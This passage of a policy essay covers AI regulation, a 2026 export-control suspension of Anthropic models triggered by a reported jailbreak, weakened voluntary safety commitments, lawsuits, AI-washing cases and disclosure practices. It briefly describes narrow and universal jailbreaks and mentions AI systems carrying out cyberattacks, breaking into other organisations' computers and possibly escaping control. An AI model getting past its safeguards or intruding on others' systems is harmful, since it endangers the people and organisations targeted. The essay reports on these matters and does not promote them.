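| OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 to shield cooperating companies from state AI laws | Partly. It wanted favourable rules, but lighter ones |
| Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 | Partly. It already published much of what the law requires, but the law spares small firms |
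| Anthropic opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI laws | No. A patchwork of state laws is hardest on firms with few lawyers, but Anthropic would also have to follow it |
| Amodei asked in November 2026 for embedded evaluators and a waiting period | Partly. Large companies can afford them more easily, but they also slow the leader |
| Amodei rejected protection from lawsuits for companies that comply | No. This is what a company seeking shelter would most want |

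The last position comes from a passage by Amodei that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with him on both points.

Sceptics can still point to the timing of Anthropic's June call for a pause, which Scientific American noted came days after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), mentions accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

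The usual reply to Sacks is that Anthropic's rivals want rules too. Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". Their support is good evidence that Anthropic didn't design the rules to beat OpenAI or Google. But all of these companies are established, so they would share any advantage over newcomers.

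Support from people with no commercial stake is more persuasive. Bristow and colleagues find that two groups of researchers who often distrust each other, one concerned with present harms and the other with loss of control, support many of the same policies. They also find that both groups think technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, a concern closer to Stigler's than to Sacks's.

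So the capture argument is a poor explanation of the companies' behavior, but it is useful for evaluating a bill. Regardless of who wrote the bill or why, a legislator can ask which firms fall just above its threshold and what compliance would cost them.

### Three weeks in June 2026

California argued for a year over two laws, but the most drastic restriction on an AI model came in a single letter. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department wrote privately to the company. According to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it switched both models off for everybody.

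The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the legal basis was probably a 2018 export law, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad.

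Most of what the public learned about the evidence came from Anthropic, the company subject to the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of program files and fix the flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had watched a demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

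"Jailbreak" here can mean a narrow one, which gets one kind of blocked answer out of a model, or a universal one, which removes all its safeguards. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and it reported that testers had found no universal one in thousands of hours of testing. "Someone has jailbroken Fable 5" could therefore be true whether the jailbreak was unimportant or alarming. Anthropic clearly benefited from the narrow reading, but its account was detailed enough for officials to contradict.

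Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered questions about the order in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He pointed to another office in the department when pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis. Other departments had not carried out a review, and Kessler said none was necessary.

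Anthropic's own publicity may have contributed. Many people had come away from the Mythos announcement with the phrase "too dangerous to release", and on 4 June the company published a report on AI that improves itself, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as more important than the dispute over access. An official who remembered those warnings and then heard that someone had got past the safeguards would have had a simple case for pulling the model, though nothing public shows that anyone reasoned this way.

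The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported, which fits a general fear of powerful models better than a grudge against Anthropic. Some people had suspected a grudge because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

The reasons for lifting the export controls were as unclear as the reasons for imposing them. Officials lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards that Anthropic had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Other developers could not tell from the episode what they would have to do to avoid the same order.

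Officials had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but that reason does not justify withholding the legal basis, the general type of danger or the steps that would remove it. Just Security argues that guidance on the threat and the remedy would have ended the speculation.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" means. The June executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the framework. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an arbitrary one. "Voluntary" can mean that no statute requires something or that a company can safely refuse, and an administration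 that campaigned against licensing benefits when people read it the second way. Publishing the framework would largely settle which meaning applies. By the test applied to developers and critics, the government's wording is strategically ambiguous too.

### Promises that change without a breach

Where there is no law, the public relies on safety norms, which are expectations about careful conduct that developers follow voluntarily. Amodei hopes that competition will strengthen them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about the practice, which would lead the other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

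It is hard to show that a company has broken a loosely worded promise. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so nobody outside can show that they have broken it as long as they still believe AI can be built safely. He also describes Anthropic's newer voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He is honest about their status, but this wording commits the company to very little.

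OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a firmer promise can gain an exception. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

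OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for some harms. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT protects few people. The argument makes much less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's runaway model doesn't make OpenAI's safer.

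OpenAI's clause could also lower standards across the industry. In a hypothetical case where outsiders can score safeguards from 0 to 10, three careful developers score 9, 8 and 8, and a newcomer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. If all three careful developers had the same clause, each could drop to 4 without breaking a promise, because it would still be more protective than the newcomer.

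The requirement to announce any change is a safeguard because it would make a drop in protections visible. But OpenAI itself decides what counts as "comparable" and "meaningfully". Someone who remembers from an older version that OpenAI will not release a high-risk model without certain protections is no longer quite right. Anthropic went further when it dropped its promise to slow down or stop regardless of what its rivals do.

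### Warnings as evidence in court

Companies that warn frankly about AI risks now also have to consider that their warnings may be quoted in lawsuits against them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The complaint relies on cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and on the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

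The plaintiffs argue the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. They also say the threat has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported them the next day.

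A judge would have to decide what those words mean, and careless public claims could cost a company money. Brockman's remark in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI was good publicity at the time, but in this lawsuit it would look like an admission unless OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had meant something else by "AGI".

A warning from an executive is good evidence that the company knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is. Swenson recalls Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The estimate was a guess and did not specify an event or a date. If Amodei was right to be worried, his warning was useful to the public. The tobacco companies, by contrast, got into trouble for denying what they knew. It would be odd for the law to treat a company that gave a useful warning worse than one that kept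 quiet.

AI companies also face other pressures to say less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a separate suit in September, which alleged that the four companies had illegally coordinated to slow down AI, potentially harming paying subscribers. Chief executives therefore risk an antitrust claim if they call for caution, and a claim like the November one if they carry on at full speed after a warning. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability.

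Company lawyers who fear lawsuits over public statements will probably prefer vague warnings to precise ones. "AI brings serious risks" is hard to use against a company, whereas a probability with a date is easy to quote in a complaint. The law could therefore encourage warnings that leave the public unsure how serious the risks are.

There is no sign yet that company leaders have stopped speaking publicly about AI risk. Eighteen days after the non-profits sued, Altman and Brockman wrote that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". If fear of lawsuits is making people more careful, it would probably first change what they write in internal emails and incident reports. Outsiders would not see the change, and historians would later lack the kind of records that proved most useful in the tobacco case.

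## Where the law draws the line between vague praise and deception

Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague statements. American courts dismiss lawsuits over puffery, which is praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on, but a claim like "98% accurate" is specific enough to test. Much of what companies say about AI falls between the two, and whether its vagueness protects the speaker depends on the audience and the occasion.

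### How regulators read an advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive advertising. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim breaks the law if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone or that the seller meant it to.

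If reasonable customers could interpret a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false interpretation. A company accused of glosslighting therefore cannot avoid liability by saying it meant the technical sense.

Sellers aren't liable for every unreasonable misunderstanding of their claims, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also judges a claim by its intended audience, so the word "reasoning" might be acceptable in a brochure for software engineers but misleading in an advertisement for a children's homework app.

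Vague praise, or puffery, is legally safe only if ordinary customers do not take it seriously. When one company called its television aerial an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected its puffery defence because the exaggerated claims around the phrase would lead people to believe it. Honest opinions are usually safe, unless listeners would reasonably take them to be stating a fact. Brockman's remark that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI would probably count as a safe opinion.

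An omission is misleading if a claim gives the wrong impression without the missing information. Sellers need not disclose everything useful, but the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. OpenAI's launch comparison of Astra with Sol, which put its caveat in a footnote, would be a hard case under this rule. OpenAI could argue that people who follow ARC-AGI-3 know what a harness is, but it was also addressing customers, and even a technology news site missed the caveat.

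Advertisers must also meet a requirement known as substantiation. The FTC (1984) expects them to have a reasonable basis for every factual claim before publishing it, and to have any tests they mention. Suppose a company that has measured nothing advertises that its assistant halves programming time, and a trial confirms the figure a year later. The company still broke the law, though the FTC would probably not pursue it.

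### The same vagueness in other settings

Ambiguity protects a witness under oath far more than it protects an advertiser. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had held one for about six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal account. The court ruled that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the lawyer can ask a follow-up question. Someone reading an advertisement can't question the advertiser in this way.

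| Setting | Which meaning counts | Does it matter what the speaker knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement to consumers | Any meaning a reasonable customer might take | No |
| Public remark that affects a share price | What a reasonable investor would understand | Yes, investors who sue must usually show intent or recklessness |
| Document for a stock market listing | What a reasonable investor would understand | Not for the company itself |
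| Testimony under oath | The literal meaning | Yes |

Tesla used the name "Autopilot" for driver assistance software. An aircraft autopilot holds a course while somebody watches, but the word can suggest to car buyers that the car drives itself. Although Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, a California administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading, in a case brought by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The judge also ruled against "Full Self-Driving Capability" and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the suspension on hold to give Tesla time to change its marketing.

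Tesla replied that no customer had complained, which is a weak defence when the question is whether a name is likely to mislead. By February 2026 the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so kept its licences, but it also sued to overturn the ruling.

Tesla's investors had less success with similar complaints. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed their lawsuit, partly because some of the statements described future plans and partly because the investors had not shown that Elon Musk knew others were false. The ambiguity that had counted against Tesla under advertising rules weakened the investors' case.

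### Claims that were false on any reading

Most enforcement over AI has dealt with simpler cases, such as AI washing. This means making false or exaggerated statements to customers or investors about a product's use of AI. In its first AI-washing cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) fined two investment advisers $400,000 in total. Both settled, as did Presto and Workado, which also appear in the table.

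| Company | Claim | What the authorities concluded or allege | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | This was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
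| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed its users' purchases | Almost no purchases were automated | Founder charged with fraud in 2025 |
| Workado, a software company | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | It was right 53% of the time on general text | Order to stop, keep evidence for future claims and notify customers |

Presto made its claims in official filings between 2021 and 2023, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Presto also presented the technology as its own when another company had supplied it. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) attributes the lack of a fine to Presto's poor finances and the steps it took to put things right. The SEC relied on a rule that requires only carelessness, so, as with Carrier's test, it did not have to prove a motive.

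The Nate case depends on motive. The Justice Department alleges that the founder, Albert Saniger, knew the automation rate was "effectively zero percent", restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and told staff the figure was a trade secret. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly made the purchases by hand. CBS News reports that he pitched investors a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day. If prosecutors can prove this, they will have the kind of evidence that historians found in the tobacco archives, and they will have it within a few years of the events.

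Workado's claim is closer to the disputes about leading AI models. According to the FTC, the company trained its detector mainly on academic writing but sold it for general use, and on general text it did little better than a coin toss. Workado had presented a narrow result as a general ability. The FTC made a similar complaint about DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

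PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are also using ordinary consumer laws against companies that overstate what their AI can do, especially when the product is meant to replace a licensed professional. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but its 2024 settlement with the Texas attorney general requires it to explain what any such measure means and how the company calculated it. A similar rule would have settled many of the arguments over hallucination rates and shares of code.

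These companies are small, and most of their claims were false on any reading. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a large developer whose claim is true in one sense and false in another.

### What a stock market listing changes

Executives already face some legal risk when they talk to journalists. Under SEC Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement made in an interview, but they generally have to show that the speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. They also have to show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

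A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, which carries much stricter liability. Buyers can sue over a material error or misleading omission in the statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked carefully, but the company generally cannot. If a company sells 100 million shares at $50 each and the price falls to $40 when an error comes out, buyers could claim up to $1 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause.

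A law that shields listed companies from many lawsuits over honest predictions does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing made Amodei's claim about 90% of code more specific by naming one company and one month, but it didn't define "contributions", so liability seems to have only partly improved the claim. Lawyers who check a filing want a record supporting every sentence. They have less reason to make sure readers understand what a number means, unless omitting the explanation would make the sentence misleading.

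EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) relays an October Reuters interview with David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, who described the agency's main concern as "accurate disclosures about material information". Reuters did not name any company under examination. SEC staff had advised in 2024 that companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, and in December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "AI". Neither is a binding rule.

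### Truthfulness about catastrophic risk

The older rules mainly protect customers and investors, so they give little protection against false reassurance to others who might die in an AI-assisted attack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage it. Developers above the law's revenue threshold also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

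The exception covers only statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so it does not protect an executive who sincerely believes a reassurance but has no grounds for it. Anthropic's rating of "low" for the risk from its models would probably qualify, since the company published a long argument for it and reviewers mostly accepted the conclusion.

SB 53's ban applies to interviews as well as documents, and to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. But it covers only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a company could mislead people about the risk of deleted files or lost jobs without breaking this rule. The law also doesn't define "materially". In consumer law the word refers to a customer's choice and in securities law to an investor's, but it is unclear whose decision a statement about catastrophe has to affect.

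Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. By April 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, or $1 million about every 18 minutes. Bad publicity would probably cost a company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. An executive who never checked the facts could have escaped that ban but would have trouble escaping California's. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed the bill brought New York's law closer to California's.

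The FTC may apply its older powers to risk claims as well. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the investigation began in the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), ABC News was told that it concerned "unfair or deceptive" acts.

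An unfair act causes people serious harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, while a deceptive act misleads them. The FTC could be asking whether it was unfair to let models break into other organisations' computers, or whether the companies' assurances about their safeguards were deceptive. It has not said publicly which conduct it is examining.

### Silence and boilerplate

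Liability for misleading statements gives companies a reason to publish less. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that investors can use Rule 10b-5 to sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A listed developer that publishes a hallucination rate with a misleading definition therefore risks a lawsuit that it would avoid by publishing no rate. Laws that require publication, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks, reduce the advantage of staying silent.

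Companies can also hide a real danger in boilerplate. Filings usually include pages of risks that "could" harm the business, and readers can't tell which ones worry executives. Courts have partly addressed this. In 2023, the federal appeals court covering California let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic would invite the same complaint if it told investors that its models "could" enter outside systems without mentioning that they already had.

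### Who decides what is accurate?

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to consider how companies' AI models answer, as well as what the companies say about them. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that customers expect answers that aim at accuracy because AI companies present their products as accurate and objective. A company that secretly steers its model towards "ideological" or other objectives may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC named Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results. Ordinary hallucinations would generally not count as deception, and a prominent disclosure could avoid the deception.

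The concern behind the proposal is reasonable. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, points out that people rely on AI for legal, financial and medical guidance, and treats the integrity of the answers as a consumer protection issue. If a company advertised a neutral assistant and secretly trained it to favour one party, customers would have a good complaint, but the FTC could already bring that case under its 1983 policy because the advertisement would be false.

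The campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the proposal in *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). They support the FTC's cases over product claims, including the one against Workado, but argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to report more accurately or print a warning that they have an ideology. They also find "accuracy" too unclear to enforce. A medical classifier is accurate if it matches the diagnosis, but a chatbot asked for career advice has no single correct answer to match.

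The FTC offered no survey of what customers expect. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the agency did not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. The campaign groups add that the FTC's own footnotes show companies making different promises. Musk's xAI sells its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who compares the two has some reason to expect different answers.

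The groups also suspect that the proposal is deliberately vague, because a developer that cannot tell where the limit is will avoid coming near it. They note that it warns about "equity" and attempts to correct "historical injustices", which casts suspicion on one side of a political argument. An unclear rule can restrain lawful speech without the FTC winning a case, and the groups warn that a later commission could apply the same power to model outputs about vaccines or the climate.

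## Disclosure practices that leave less room for confusion

The law punishes misleading statements far more readily than silence, so a developer can often leave out an awkward fact. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this should not work for long. If customers know a company could prove how good its product is, they will take its silence as bad news, so nearly every company will do better by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

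### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose a laboratory privately grades five AI models for reliability, giving each a different grade from 1 to 5. Each developer learns its own model's grade and can publish or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be reliable.

If none of the five developers publishes its grade, customers expect the average, which is 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 then lose money, so they publish their grades, and the average among the rest falls.

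| Grades of the silent developers | Grade customers expect from a silent developer | Who now does better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody, since customers can already infer the last grade |

This works only if customers know that the developer has a grade to publish. Suppose there are ten developers and the laboratory has graded five of them, one at each grade from 1 to 5. The other five have models that average 3, and customers don't know which five they are. If the developers with a 1 and a 2 keep quiet, there are seven silent developers, whose models average 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. The developer with a 2 therefore gains by keeping quiet, and the unravelling stops. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye published a general version of this argument in 1985.

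Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer has run, so the developer can often leave out a test without anyone noticing. A developer that lists every test it ran, even if it keeps some results secret, can no longer do this. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote that it had not measured how well it screens its training tasks.

### Trusting readers and needless complexity

The economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in the laboratory. In one experiment, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Senders showed the high numbers and often withheld the low ones. Receivers who saw no number guessed too high on average, so senders earned more by withholding low numbers than by showing them. Receivers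 kept guessing too high unless they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

In another experiment, senders had to report the number truthfully but could show it plainly or as a string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose a complex form more than half the time and benefited because receivers made mistakes. Jin and her colleagues suspect that some receivers didn't realise why the report was complicated, and that others overrated their own arithmetic.

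The stakes in these games were small, and a professional analyst would be more suspicious than most of the players. But customers of AI companies get the true number late, if at all, so they have less chance to learn than the players who got feedback.

A system card of several hundred pages can mislead readers. Someone who finds nothing about a danger in the pages they read may assume there is nothing to find, and few people will see a fact in a footnote on page 180, even though it is public. Length is only weak evidence that a developer is being deliberately unclear, since developers run more tests than they used to and specialists complain when details are missing. A short front page could serve everyone else if it had the same headings in the same order for every model. Someone other than the developer should choose the headings, since a company will tend to pick ones under which it does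 well.

### Version, conditions and attempts

The easiest way to improve a capability claim is to state the exact model version, the harness and settings, the date, and the number of attempts behind the score. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol would have misled far fewer people if it had listed the settings next to the two scores. The number of attempts is particularly useful because readers can correct for it, for example by discounting a score that is the best of ten.

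A company can still game this by deciding what counts as an attempt. A team that stops a run halfway because the score looks poor, changes a setting and starts again may honestly believe it has made one attempt. Publishing the log of all runs would deal with this problem. A company can also state its test conditions accurately but choose ones that no customer will ever have. To address this, it can add a score for the product as sold.

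### Thresholds fixed before testing

If a developer waits until it has seen the results to decide what counts as dangerous, it can nearly always conclude that its model is safe. Setting a threshold in advance prevents this only if the developer also decides in advance how to measure the model against it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when AI doubles the pace of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording is equally true of 1.97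 and 1.1, and Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by writing "about two".

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but the result depends heavily on the measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up about 1.8 times, which is below Anthropic's threshold. If progress has tripled, the figure is 2.6, which is above it. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of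 its threshold even if everyone involved is honest.

A company can also set a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, or raise it when a model gets close. Neither is easy to hide if the company publishes the threshold with a date and keeps the old versions online.

### Reporting standards

A reporting standard lists what every report must include, so readers can notice what is missing. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities, beginning with benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and includes a three-page template. A developer that follows it has to explain what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the company's decisions.

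Standards restore part of the unravelling argument, because a blank box in a familiar form looks like a refusal, while readers rarely notice a missing paragraph in a document that the company designed itself. But many companies will leave boxes blank if they face no consequences for doing so. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 17.4% of model cards, the short descriptions that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in.

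A developer can also fill in every box without saying much, for example by writing that "experts" tested the model for "an extended period". A standard for reporting tests does not require developers to run good tests, or to report tests with unfavorable results.

### Words tied to numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed ranges:

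| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Publishing a scale that defines probability words is not enough, because few people look it up. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

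The lower end of the IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse for AI developers to copy unchanged when describing catastrophic risks. A 9% yearly risk counts as "very unlikely", yet it becomes a 38% risk over five years. A scale for AI would need steps such as one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and a stated time period.

Anthropic's objection that a precise figure suggests knowledge it lacks is serious, and a company could exploit that impression by inventing a small number. The IPCC deals with this problem by separately reporting its confidence in each finding, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. A developer could likewise write "about one in 1,000, low confidence". It could also build a record by forecasting events that outsiders can check within months, such as whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak for a new model by a certain date. If about a tenth of a company's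 10% forecasts come true, that is a reason to place some trust in its other numbers, though less for events very unlike those it has forecast before.

### Corrections and staff reports

A correction helps only if it reaches the people who saw the mistake. OpenAI's dated log of changes to the Astra system card is good practice, but customers who read the launch announcement had no reason to open it. The correction should appear wherever the error did, with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

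Companies can game corrections by waiting until attention has moved on, or by fixing small errors and calling a large one a "clarification". Journalists can make this worse by treating every correction as a scandal, which discourages companies from publishing any. It is fairer to judge a developer by how quickly it corrects errors and whether it is slower to correct errors that made it look good.

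Some errors come out only because an employee reports them. California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing staff who report certain catastrophic dangers to the authorities or inside the company, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so it would have done little for an economist at OpenAI who thought the company was suppressing research on jobs. A company could also shrink the protected group by changing job descriptions.

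An employee who makes a report may be mistaken or have a grievance, so someone still has to check it, preferably a person who has access to the company's records but doesn't work there.

### Outside evaluators

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports, in one case on terms that would have let the company veto the review. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get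 less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's first assessment under this kind of access, which estimated the pace of research, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

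METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible for details of how the company trains its models, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason.

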